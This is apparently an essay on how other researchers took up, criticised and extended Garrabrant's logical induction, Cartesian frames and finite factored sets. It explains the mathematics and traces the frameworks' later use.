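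## Logical induction: a theorem that others use as a tool

Logical induction is the oldest of Garrabrant's three frameworks, so other people have had the most time to continue it. He also had more help with it than he later had with finite factored sets. Five people at MIRI wrote *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), and they thanked thirteen others by name, including Demski and Eisenstat.

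### Uncertainty about what already follows

Logical uncertainty is doubt about something a person could work out from what they already know, given enough time, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. It differs from doubt about how a coin landed, which can only be settled by looking. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic every statement implies every true statement. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

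The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. Several later writers proposed applying the rule only after somebody has proved that A implies B. But this leaves open what probability a statement should have before such a proof exists, when there may already be good evidence for the statement. For example, Yitang Zhang's 2014 bound on the gaps between primes seemed to make the twin prime conjecture more likely, and Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a principled way to say by how much.

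Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that a good method ought to have, most of them from earlier literature. No method can have them all. For example, no computable method can end up with logically consistent beliefs and also become certain of every general claim whose instances it has all confirmed. They designed their method around only two of the properties, being computable and being hard to exploit through betting, and proved that ten others follow from these.

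### Sentences as shares

The idea of testing beliefs through bets goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who argued that a person whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. This test is too strict for logical uncertainty, since a bookmaker can guarantee a win by knowing one logical fact that the other person doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the test to allow some losses, but not unlimited losses to a betting strategy that a computer can work out quickly.

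In logical induction, a share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence and has to buy or sell shares at that price. The price of φ on day *n*, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is the reasoner's probability for φ. A market is a computable sequence of these daily price lists. A deductive process slowly proves theorems, adding them to a list and never removing any. The list on day *n*, written $D_n$, is finite. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

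A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. It must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price never causes a sudden jump in the number of shares traded. A trader is efficiently computable if it can write down the strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.

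Suppose φ and its negation each cost $0.60. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader will owe $1 and gain $0.20, without needing to know what φ is about. If the prices never change, the trader can repeat this every day and make unlimited profits. The continuity rule prevents the trader from selling a whole pair as soon as the prices add up to more than $1, but the trader can sell a fraction of a pair equal to the excess over $1. Here that is a fifth of a pair, for a profit of $0.04 a day, which still adds up without limit.

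Many shares never pay out, because nobody ever proves or refutes the sentence. The definition therefore values a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. A world marks each sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is plausible on day *n* if it makes everything in $D_n$ true. Checking this is a matter of the form of the sentences, which a computer can do, so a plausible world may contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. A trader *T* exploits the market if the set

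$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The expression inside the set is the net value, in world $\mathbb{W}$, of everything the trader has bought and sold by day *n*, including cash. Exploiting a market thus means risking a limited amount for unlimited gains. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, relative to the given deductive process. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

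Traders can gain from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the deductive process proves "φ or ψ" but will never prove either alone. A trader who bought ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30 paid $5 for shares now worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### How the algorithm sets prices

It is not obvious that any market can meet the criterion, because traders react to the same day's prices. For example, the sentence "This sentence's price today is below $0.50" is true if its price is below $0.50, so everyone should buy it, and false otherwise, so everyone should sell it. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at $0.50, no price would stop them from trading. The continuity rule prevents this, because a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

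The algorithm has four steps:

1. List every efficiently computable trader. The list goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program that has not produced a valid strategy within its limit trades nothing that day.
2. Give each trader a budget of *b* dollars, for every whole number *b*, and scale down its orders so that it can never lose more than that in any plausible world.
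3. Combine all these budgeted traders into one trading firm. The *k*th trader joins on day *k*, and its version with budget *b* has weight $2^{-k-b}$.
4. Choose prices at which the firm's trades on day *n* gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

The fourth step uses a fixed-point theorem. For a list of prices *V*, let $T(V)[\phi]$ be the number of shares of φ the firm would buy at those prices, with a negative number meaning that it sells. Then adjust every price by the rule

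$$\text{fix}(V)(\phi) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\phi) + T(V)[\phi])\big).$$

This raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, while keeping prices between $0 and $1. The firm trades only finitely many sentences on any day, so the possible price lists form a cube with finitely many dimensions, and the rule maps this cube continuously into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that the rule leaves at least one price list unchanged. At those prices, the firm wants to buy φ only if its price is already $1 and wants to sell φ only if its price is already $0, and neither trade can make a profit. If the price of φ is anywhere in between, the firm does not trade it. For example, if the firm wants 0.7 − *p* shares of a sentence at price *p*, the fixed point is $0.70.

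Because Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to find the fixed point, the algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to that point. The firm's profits then never exceed $1 in total, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on stays below 1. If an efficiently computable trader could exploit the market, the firm would own a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and could lose at most $2 on all the others, so its profits would be unlimited too. Since its profits are limited, no such trader exists.

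### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove each of the main properties by supposing that it fails and describing a trader who could get rich from the failure.

The price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept falling below one level and rising above a higher one, a trader could buy low and sell high forever while never holding more than one share. The final prices also obey the laws of probability. Every theorem ends up at $1, every refutable sentence at $0, and the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B when the two are mutually exclusive.

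A more useful property is that prices can become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and nobody can prove the general rule. The statement "on input *n*, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down for each *n*, even when checking it would take centuries. The criterion guarantees that the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches $1, however long its proof is. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these statements for less than they are worth and profit once they were proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. When there is no pattern to find, prices approach frequencies. For example, if no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" on day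 *n* approaches $0.10.

Logical inductors also have sensible beliefs about themselves, which matters for an agent like Emmy, who is part of the world she reasons about. For a sentence stating that its own price on day *n* is below $0.80, the price on that day approaches $0.80 as *n* grows, getting so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. On average, a logical inductor also expects its later prices to equal its present ones, so it never predicts that they will move in a particular direction.

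### No deadline for good beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of the problem. It runs an ever-growing number of traders and searches for prices by brute force. They do not give its running time, which depends heavily on the order in which it lists traders and fractions.

The other main weakness is that the guarantees apply only in the long run, which a faster algorithm would not change. A market that meets the criterion will still meet it if somebody replaces its prices, which represent beliefs, with nonsense on any finite number of days, even a million, because traders can make only a finite profit from the nonsense.

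No one can calculate in general when the beliefs will become good, either. Suppose a program could give, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. Anyone could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching both for a proof and, across smaller and smaller margins, for a later day than the given one when the price was still too low. If the sentence is a theorem, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the search will find such a day once the margin is small enough. But no program can tell in every case whether a sentence is a theorem of arithmetic, so no program can calculate these days. This argument applies to every logical inductor, not just the one in the paper.

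### From beliefs to choices

The five researchers published a shorter account of the criterion the following year, in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017). The criterion inspired part of the most substantial later work, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer wanted a theory of choice for agents that cannot work out everything.

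Such an agent can't be built just by having a logical inductor estimate the reward from each action and taking the action with the highest estimate. As Garrabrant explained in 2017, the agent never observes the outcomes of actions it doesn't take, so bad estimates of their rewards are never corrected. Having the agent sometimes act at random would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues, like Garrabrant, don't think a theory of rationality should require this.

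Their theory does without probabilities for sentences. In each round an agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has a class of hypotheses to consider. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- On average, in the long run, its estimates are no higher than the rewards it receives.
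- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for not believing it. It must keep testing the hypothesis by following its advice, and in those tests the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and an option that gives 1 if the agent's program picks the sure reward, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything would know its own choice in advance and would then want to choose the opposite, which is a contradiction. Suppose instead that the agent considers a hypothesis that recommends the sure reward and promises 0.5. Following this hypothesis always yields 0.5, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least 0.5. Since the agent must not overestimate,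 it must also receive at least 0.5 on average. The other option gives nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the sure reward in nearly every round. The same reasoning applies to a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem, where following the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect $10" always yields $10.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, capped at its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose their money. Small allowances let poor hypotheses try again occasionally. This design keeps the 2016 idea of giving programs influence according to their winnings, but it needs no fixed point. It also takes much less computation, since the agent needs only slightly more computing time than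 the hypotheses it considers.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the agent has no system of beliefs about mathematics. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they could change the conditions to guarantee the consistency that logical inductors have. They also conjecture that logical inductors, with some randomization, could be used to build this kind of agent.

### Bets that nothing settles

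Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, came to logical induction from prediction markets, where people trade shares in claims about the future. Such a market works for claims that events will eventually prove, such as "Bob will die", or refute, such as "Bob is immortal". But no finite set of results can prove or refute some claims, such as a claim about what the results of an experiment would tend towards if scientists repeated it forever.

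Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty, but have three objections to using it for their problem:

- It makes no special use of the words "every" and "some", so it doesn't connect the price of "some number has this property" with the prices of the individual cases in the way probability theory would.
- It depends on a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic and does not explain why anyone should trust that theory.
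- It does not extend easily beyond formal logic.

The third objection is disputable, because Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested that the same method could learn patterns in webcam images. The first is partly a complaint that the method doesn't do something no computable method could fully do. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the final prices in their own market also lack the ideal connection.

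In their market, a share is a place in a game between a player who defends a claim and one who attacks it. The owner of a share in "some number has this property" may exchange it for a share in a claim about a finite set of numbers, such as "7 or 12 has this property". The owner of a share in "every number has this property" must let the opponent choose the finite set. After enough exchanges, the remaining claim is one that someone can check. Prices converge, and the limit is $1 for any claim that a computable strategy can defend against every computable attack. Little is known about claims for which neither side has such a strategy.

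The proof that nobody can exploit this market closely follows the one from 2016. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh again list the traders, give them limited funds, combine them and set prices so that the combination cannot win. But in their market, traders place a separate order for each claim, so finding a price takes elementary arithmetic instead of Brouwer's theorem.

### An established result in 2026

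*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, suggests another use for logical induction. It considers programs that read each other's source code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. An agent may not have such a proof in the time available, so it may need to estimate what an unfamiliar program will do, and logical induction is one way to make that estimate.

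But the open problem at the end of that part of the survey is about the length of proofs in a version of Löb's theorem, and the computer-checked proofs in Lean that Levine cites there are about cooperation between programs. A mathematician who came to the field through this discussion would learn what logical induction is for but wouldn't find a problem about it to solve.

### Who pursued the open questions

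Garrabrant and colleagues ended their paper with four open questions. The first is how a logical inductor could concentrate on the one sentence that matters for a decision. The second is how it should handle questions about impossible situations. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but since its proof in 1994, strict logic allows any conclusion from that assumption. The third is how old evidence should support a new theory, as Mercury's long-known orbit supported Einstein's. The fourth is whether a fast approximation, using only simple traders in a limited domain, would work well in practice.

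| Open question in 2016 | What the 2023 and 2024 papers did about it |
|---|---|
| Concentrating on one sentence | Neither paper solves it. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could give the best use of limited computing time for every problem. |
| Impossible situations | Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question for choices, by judging an agent only on rewards it actually receives. |
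| Old evidence | Neither paper takes it up. |
| Efficiency | Both use simpler mechanisms, but for different tasks. Neither tests a fast logical inductor. |

The most progress was on impossible situations, and it involved Demski, who had written two other papers with Garrabrant in 2016 and was still at MIRI in 2023. His coauthors, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, were at Carnegie Mellon University. They all thanked Eisenstat and Nisan Stiennon, whom Garrabrant's team had also thanked seven years earlier. The 2016 paper does not name Levine, or Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh of the University of Warwick. So strangers could understand the framework well enough to criticize it and reuse its central proof, but the work closest to its open questions involved a former collaborator.

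Some work on the criterion remained unpublished, and a newcomer could not have learned of it from the 2016 paper. In an online discussion, one researcher said it was puzzling that, under the paper's definition, a trader could exploit a market that posted a logical inductor's final prices from the first day and never changed them. The researcher had studied a weaker criterion that allows such fixed prices, and credited Eisenstat with most of the proof of the main result. As the researcher remembered it, the two criteria agree for any method that works with every deductive process, so the choice between them matters little. The researcher also thought the 2016 paper should have focused on such methods.

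These histories only partly support the hypothesis that users continue a framework after its architect leaves. Demski, Pallavi Sudhir and their coauthors all needed something that logical induction did not provide, so they had a reason to work on it, like software users who fix the bugs they run into. But they built new theories for their own purposes instead of repairing the old one. Their work kept the idea of a market of competing programs in use, but three of the four questions from 2016 stayed roughly where Garrabrant and his coauthors had left them.

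## Cartesian frames and the move to a new framework

Garrabrant was the sole developer of Cartesian frames from the start. He presented them in twelve posts between 22 October and 11 November 2020, after about a year of work. He tried hard to recruit other people. In the first post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), he asked for collaborators and hoped that a decent-sized group would come to use frames as readily as the standard model of an agent. He also scheduled four Sunday sessions to answer questions. By the end of the year he was working on what he thought frames lacked.

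### What an agent can ensure and observe

A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds *W* consists of a set *A* of options for an agent, a set *E* of options for its environment, and a function that gives a world for each pair:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

If the sets are finite, the frame is a table. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the environment's, and each cell contains the resulting world. In Garrabrant's main example, an agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is either rainy or sunny.

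| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

The theory treats a property as the set *S* of all worlds that have it. An agent can ensure *S* if at least one row lies entirely inside *S*:

$$\text{Ensure}(C) = \{\, S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A\ \ \forall e \in E,\ \ a \cdot e \in S \,\}$$

The agent can prevent *S* if at least one row lies entirely outside *S*, and it controls *S* if it can both ensure and prevent *S*. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can ensure that it stays dry by carrying the umbrella, but it cannot prevent staying dry, because the sun may shine.

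Observation also depends only on the table. An agent can observe *S* if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches one of them whenever the resulting world is in *S* and matches the other whenever it isn't. In other words, the agent can make its choice depend on whether *S* is true. The agent in the table cannot observe rain, since it has no option that means carrying the umbrella in rain and leaving it at home in sun. An agent that looks out of the window first has two more rows:

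| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella only in rain** | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| **Umbrella only in sun** | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |

With all four rows, the agent can observe rain. It also gains control over whether its umbrella matches the weather. Carrying an umbrella can be described as a basic action and matching the weather as a policy built from such actions, but the reverse description is equally valid in the framework.

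Some of the consequences are odd. An agent with only one option can observe everything, because it has no choice that its observations would have to affect. An agent that can choose any world, without interference from the environment, can observe only what is certain anyway. If the umbrella table has an extra column in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born, the agent controls nothing, because it cannot ensure any property the meteor world lacks or prevent any property it has. The agent can still ensure that, if no meteor strikes, it has an umbrella.

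Garrabrant proved that an agent can't both control and observe the same property if there is at least one environment. Suppose it could do both for *S*. Because it controls *S*, it has one row entirely inside *S* and another entirely outside. Because it observes *S*, it must also have a third row that matches the outside row whenever the third row's result is in *S*, and matches the inside row whenever that result is not in *S*. In any column, a third-row result in *S* would have to come from the outside row, and a result outside *S* would have to come from the inside row, so both cases are impossible. Garrabrant saw a hint of time in this result, since what an agent can observe seems to come before what it can control.

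### Relations between frames

A morphism translates one frame into another. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) explains this with the example of a driver choosing a route, with numbers representing how much she likes each outcome.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside road** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Country road** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At first she knows only the seaside road and the highway, so her frame has two rows. Then she discovers the country road. A morphism from the smaller frame to the larger one sends each option forward to an option in the larger frame, and each environment in the larger frame back to one in the smaller. If *g* is the forward map and *h* the backward map, they must satisfy

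$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

for every option *a* in the smaller frame and every environment *f* in the larger one, where the dot and the star are the two frames' functions. The result must be the same whether one translates the option or the environment. Here both maps simply match the labels. No morphism goes the other way, because the country road always gives a 6 and nothing in the smaller frame does.

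The sum of two frames has an agent that can choose any option available to either original agent. Their tensor has an agent that can do whatever the two agents could do as a team. The dual of a frame swaps agent and environment, so in the umbrella example the weather takes the role of the agent and the person carrying the umbrella becomes part of the environment.

Sums can introduce environments that make little sense. If one driver can only take the seaside road and another can only take the highway, the environment of their sum must specify the weather for each driver separately. Three kinds of weather become nine combinations, including rain for one driver and sun for the other, even if both would be driving in the same weather. Garrabrant calls such cases spurious environments, and he defined variants of the sum and tensor that can leave some of them out.

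Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians had been studying for decades, so none of this required new mathematical objects. *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* (2024) describes a Chu space as two sets and a relation between them. For example, any ordered set gives a table with its elements as both rows and columns, where each cell records whether the row's element is less than or equal to the column's. The cells of a Cartesian frame contain worlds instead of a yes or a no. Morphisms between frames are the standard maps between Chu spaces. Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman arrived at the same structure in the 1990s while studying the flow of information.

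Any theorem about Chu spaces also holds for Cartesian frames, so the bus factor for the underlying mathematics is well above one. Garrabrant used a new name because he was interested in what the tables imply about agency, which raises different mathematical questions. A specialist in Chu spaces would have no particular reason to study those questions, such as when an agent can observe whether it is raining.

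### Time and subagents

The standard model of an agent starts with inputs, outputs and a sequence of moments. Garrabrant wanted to derive all of these from the table. He compared this to reconstructing a game from a table of strategies and outcomes, without knowing who moved when or what the players knew at the time. If inputs and outputs were derived, they could be approximate, and less would depend on exactly where one draws the boundary around an agent. For instance, nobody would have to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words.

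He also wanted to describe agents inside other agents, which traditional models describe poorly. An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options, like the driver after she has promised not to take the country road. A multiplicative subagent is like one member of a team, and in its frame the other members' choices are part of the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent can be constructed in two steps, by removing some of the larger agent's options and then making part of the remaining choice belong to the environment.

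The last post, *Time in Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), applies this to an agent that acts more than once. Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, then Zoe chooses the second, then Yosef chooses the third. Yosef has eight options, since he can combine either first digit with any of four rules for the third: always 0, always 1, copy Zoe's digit or reverse it. In this frame he cannot observe Zoe's digit, because he has to choose the first digit without knowing hers.

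Once Yosef has chosen the first digit, that choice can count as part of the environment. There are then four environments, one for each possible pair of first two digits, and Yosef has sixteen options, one for each rule that sets the third digit from those two. He can now observe Zoe's digit. Each moment corresponds to a way of grouping possible histories, with two histories in the same group if they agree up to that moment. Garrabrant proved that as these groupings become finer, the agent can gain observations but not control.

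This account of time is incomplete because it leaves open which groupings count as moments. Garrabrant wrote that he had only touched the surface of the subject, and he listed ten directions for future work under the post. One was a better account of time, based on how finely a subagent could choose one thing while observing another. He hoped further work on subagents would help with committees and with keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. He called the connection to logical uncertainty a major open problem, since frames take a set of possible worlds for granted. He also thought somebody better at category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them, could rebuild the whole framework and greatly improve it.

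The list brought at least one useful reply. Garrabrant had guessed that a single definition might cover two ways an agent can come to observe more, first by time passing and second by describing the world in less detail. A commenter sketched a proof that an example of the second could not be produced by the first. Garrabrant was still excited about frames and wanted more people to work on them, but he did not expect to write about them again for a while.

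### From frames to factored sets

Garrabrant left frames because they assume that the agent's and the environment's choices can vary independently. In the interview with Filan, he compared this assumption with the function that defines a frame. A function can be described as a relation with an extra condition, that every input has exactly one output. He wanted conditions that would explain the independence in the same way, and the search led him to orthogonality, the notion of independence at the centre of finite factored sets.

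A finite factored set is a finite set of possibilities together with a list of independent questions whose answers pick out exactly one possibility. A frame with finitely many options is close to the special case with two questions, one about the agent's choice and one about the environment's, except that the factored set doesn't mark which question is the agent's. The correspondence is easy to get wrong. During the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Ramana Kumar, who had already formalized the theory of frames, suggested that the set of possibilities was similar to the set of worlds in a frame. Garrabrant corrected him. The set of possibilities corresponds to the set of pairs of agent and environment choices, and two pairs may lead to the same world.

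Factored sets replaced the Cartesian frames account of time. In 2021, Garrabrant thought that factored sets captured a meaningful notion of time and that frames had mostly failed to. Factored sets also let him redefine observation in terms of orthogonality.

Garrabrant wasn't sure about his translation of subagents from Cartesian frames into factored sets. If a team affects the world only through its official decisions, anyone who knows those decisions learns nothing more about the world from what one member said in a private meeting. In factored sets, this condition makes the member a subagent of the team. The condition still holds if the member and the world trade places, but the definition for frames doesn't have this symmetry, and Garrabrant told Filan that the translation might have lost something. Filan asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would help. Garrabrant didn't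 want to do that, and said he was a little more confused about how to define an agent than he had been before factored sets.

He hoped to carry much of the work on frames over to the new framework, but he does not seem to have published a full translation. He had found a flaw in the foundations of frames, and his replacement handled time better but agents perhaps worse. Anyone who continued working on frames risked solving problems that the new framework would make irrelevant.

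### A version for philosophers and one for a computer

Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild rewrote the theory for philosophers in September 2021, with Garrabrant as a coauthor. Philosophers who study decisions usually take an agent's possible acts as given and ask which is best. Garrabrant and colleagues propose using frames to study the acts themselves, focusing on subagents and different levels of description.

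In one example in the paper, an agent can ask for chocolate or not. There are four environments, because the fruit may be apples or oranges and chocolate may or may not be available. If the agent likes chocolate best and both fruits equally, and the description records only how much it enjoys the snack, the apple and orange columns become identical. Merging them leaves two environments, one with chocolate and one without. This bears on an old worry of the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked what guarantees that the best act in a simplified description of a decision is still best in a fuller one. The paper provides a language for stating this problem but does not solve it.

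The paper also suggests using frames to study whether rational people can form an irrational group. Some earlier work judged a group by whether its members succeeded individually. With frames, the group is an agent with its own options, so one can judge it by the same standard as its members.

The rewriting made the framework available to a new audience but did little to advance its open questions. Its main text leaves out the theory of observation and the account of time. Its conclusion again calls for a version based on category theory and adds further tasks, such as putting probabilities on environments and working out the general structure of subagents. No later philosophical paper seems to take these up.

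Kumar contributed a formalization in HOL, a program that checks proofs written in higher-order logic. In the text chat during the talk on *Finite Factored Sets*, he said that his work on frames had recently become public and that he was now doing the same for factored sets. When Filan asked why HOL was a good choice, Kumar said it was mainly because he knew it well. His repository specifies one version of HOL for checking the proofs. There seems to be no public record of anyone rebuilding them with a later version, so a successor might have to repair them and would need to know HOL to do so.

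Kumar evidently understood Cartesian frames in detail, and he moved on to factored sets within months of Garrabrant doing so. If a framework's closest readers follow its founder to the next one, the number of people who understand the old framework is a poor predictor of how many will continue it.

### The comparison with boundaries

In July 2022 Andrew Critch, whom Garrabrant had thanked for conversations about frames, began a series of posts on "boundaries", which separate a living thing or other system from its surroundings. Garrabrant compared the two ideas that autumn in *Boundaries vs Frames*. In his usage there, a boundary divides a collection of objects into those inside and those outside, while a frame divides the possible states of the world into a part that belongs to the agent and an independent part that belongs to the environment.

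Suppose the world consists of three lamps, each on or off. A boundary around one lamp separates it from the other two. The matching frame describes each of the world's eight possible states by pairing one of two inside states with one of four outside states. Every boundary gives a frame, but some frames have no matching boundary. For example, the inside could be whether the first two lamps are in the same state, and the outside could be the states of the first and third lamps. These also combine to give all eight states, but the inside is not a lamp or a group of lamps. Garrabrant thought this extra generality would matter for things like memes and algorithms, which are not simply collections of physical objects.

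Critch largely agreed, but wanted "boundary" to also cover social boundaries, which do not follow the division of the world into particles. He also suggested "Cartesian factorization" as a clearer name than "Cartesian frame". Garrabrant saw little benefit in renaming frames and said he cared more about building up factored sets.

Yet the same post shows that he had become less confident in factored sets. They had largely been an attempt to find the one true way to divide the world into independent parts, and over the past year he had come to think that it would not be so simple. He had expressed a similar doubt in a footnote to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* in 2020. This doubt restores some of the appeal of frames, because many incompatible frames can describe the same set of worlds. A newcomer who read only the two papers from 2021 would not learn about the flaw that made Garrabrant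 leave frames or his later doubts about factored sets.

Critch's idea attracted others. By May 2023 someone had compiled the work on boundaries and AI safety, and that November organizers invited applications to a workshop on the subject. People remained interested in where an agent ends and its environment begins, but mostly under another name and with another person setting the direction.

### Uses since 2021

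Frames received attention at first. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, devoted an issue of the Alignment Newsletter to summarizing all the posts. Ben Pace, reviewing the best LessWrong posts of 2020, wrote that the first post on frames had given him a new perspective on his life by making him ask which facts about the world he could force to be true. He had needed several readings and some examples to understand the idea.

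The number of later posts that link to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, not counting comments, gives a rough idea of how interest changed.

| Year | Posts linking to the introduction |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 8 |
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2024 | 1 |
| 2025, to November | 1 |

Even the count of 23 posts overstates how much people used the framework. Five are about LessWrong's review of 2020 or the book that came out of it, four are about finite factored sets, and four are about boundaries. A few of the others look more like attempts to build on frames, including one from February 2021 that relates them to generalised models, another formalism. Counting links misses research that cites only the paper or a later post, but there is little sign of a large literature elsewhere.

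The clearest later use of Cartesian frames is in Marks (2024), *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*. Marks treats a language model as a simulator that can produce many characters. To describe worlds with several agents, he replaces the table of rows and columns with one that has a separate dimension for each agent. He then argues that one simulated character cannot prove another safe by inspecting its design, and proposes studying simpler simulations instead. Marks acknowledges that Garrabrant's framework could already represent several agents by combining frames, and says he chose the extra dimensions because they were easier to use in his model. His paper adapts the notation to a new purpose but does not advance Garrabrant's questions about time and subagents beyond where they stood in 2020.

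## Finite factored sets and the people who took them over

Finite factored sets are the clearest case of other people taking over one of Garrabrant's frameworks. He designed the theory as an alternative to causal graphs and presented it in a talk in May 2021 and a paper that September. By the end of 2024, Magdalena Wache and Matthias Mayer, who had no part in the 2021 paper, had rewritten most of the theory for a different audience.

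### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out what such a graph implies about data. Much depends on how the arrows meet at a node:

- Rain wets the road, and a wet road causes accidents. Rain and accidents are correlated, but to someone who already knows the road is wet, rain says nothing more about accidents.
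- Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings. The two are correlated, but not among days of the same temperature.
- Burglars and earthquakes both set off an alarm. They are unrelated until the alarm rings. After that, evidence of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

The alarm is a collider, a node where two arrows meet head to head. D-separation is the rule that combines these cases. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) defines it using walks, which go from node to node along the arrows in either direction. X and Y are d-connected given Z if some walk between them has all its colliders in Z and all its other nodes outside Z. Otherwise, they are d-separated. By a theorem from around 1990, X and Y are d-separated given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph.

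Researchers can use this theorem in reverse by looking for the graphs that would produce the independences in their data. Often several graphs fit. If they know only that two variables are correlated, for example, the arrow could point either way.

Garrabrant admired Pearl's theory but thought it took too much for granted, because somebody has to supply the list of variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), he gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong variables. Including every variable that anyone could define would not solve the problem, because many of them would be functions of one another, and Pearl's method cannot handle that without experimental data.

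### A set as a product of factors

A partition divides a set into non-overlapping parts. It amounts to a question about the elements, with one part for each answer. For the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, one such question is whether a number is small (0 or 1) or large (2 or 3). A factorization is a collection of questions, each with at least two possible answers, such that any choice of one answer to each question leaves exactly one element. A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization, and the questions in the factorization are its factors.

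The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations:

| Factors | How they pick out the number 2 |
|---|---|
| Which number is it? | 2 |
| Small or large? Even or odd? | large, even |
| Small or large? Inner (1 or 2) or outer (0 or 3)? | large, inner |
| Even or odd? Inner or outer? | even, inner |

There are no other factorizations, because the numbers of answers must multiply to four, which allows only one question with four answers or two questions with two answers each. The parts of a factor must also be equal in size, and only three questions split the set into two pairs. Any two of these questions form a factorization, but all three together do not, because no number is small, even and inner.

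A set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, while a set with 24 elements has more than 4 × 10²¹. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not list these counts, and he added them in April 2021.

The history of a question *X*, written *h*(*X*), is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it. Orthogonality and time both come from comparing histories:

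$$X \perp Y \iff h(X) \cap h(Y) = \varnothing, \qquad X \le Y \iff h(X) \subseteq h(Y)$$

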